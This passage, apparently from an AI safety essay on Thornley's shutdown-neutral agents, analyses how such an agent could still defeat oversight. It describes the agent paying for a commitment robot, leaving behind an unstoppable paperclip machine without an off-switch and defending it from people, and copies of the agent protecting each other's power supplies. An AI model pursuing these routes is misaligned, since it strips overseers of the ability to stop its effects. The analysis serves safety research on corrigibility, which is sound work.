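If the robot costs $1, the agent does not build it. With Thornley's rule for adding up the lengths, the agent would build it at any price below about 42 cents. Thornley expects such commitments to be costly in practice, and adds that a neutral agent would choose the cheapest way to make such a commitment, even if people were then almost certain to notice and shut it down.

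A simpler plan may be harder to prevent, although this goes beyond Thornley's own argument. Suppose a paperclip maker cares about all the paperclips that result from its actions, including those made after its own shutdown. However long the agent runs, it can then get more paperclips by leaving behind a machine that keeps working, and by protecting that machine from people who want to stop it. The agent is neutral only about its own shutdown, and Thornley points out that it can still avoid other kinds of damage, such as being hit by a car. Losing the machine would count as damage of that kind. The machine needs no preferences or training, since it can simply lack an off-switch.

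Copies of the agent could cause the same trouble. Each would accept its own shutdown but might protect the other's power supply, because two machines make more paperclips than one. Designers could try to make the agent neutral about when the whole group stops, but they would have to define which machines, programs and people belong to the group.
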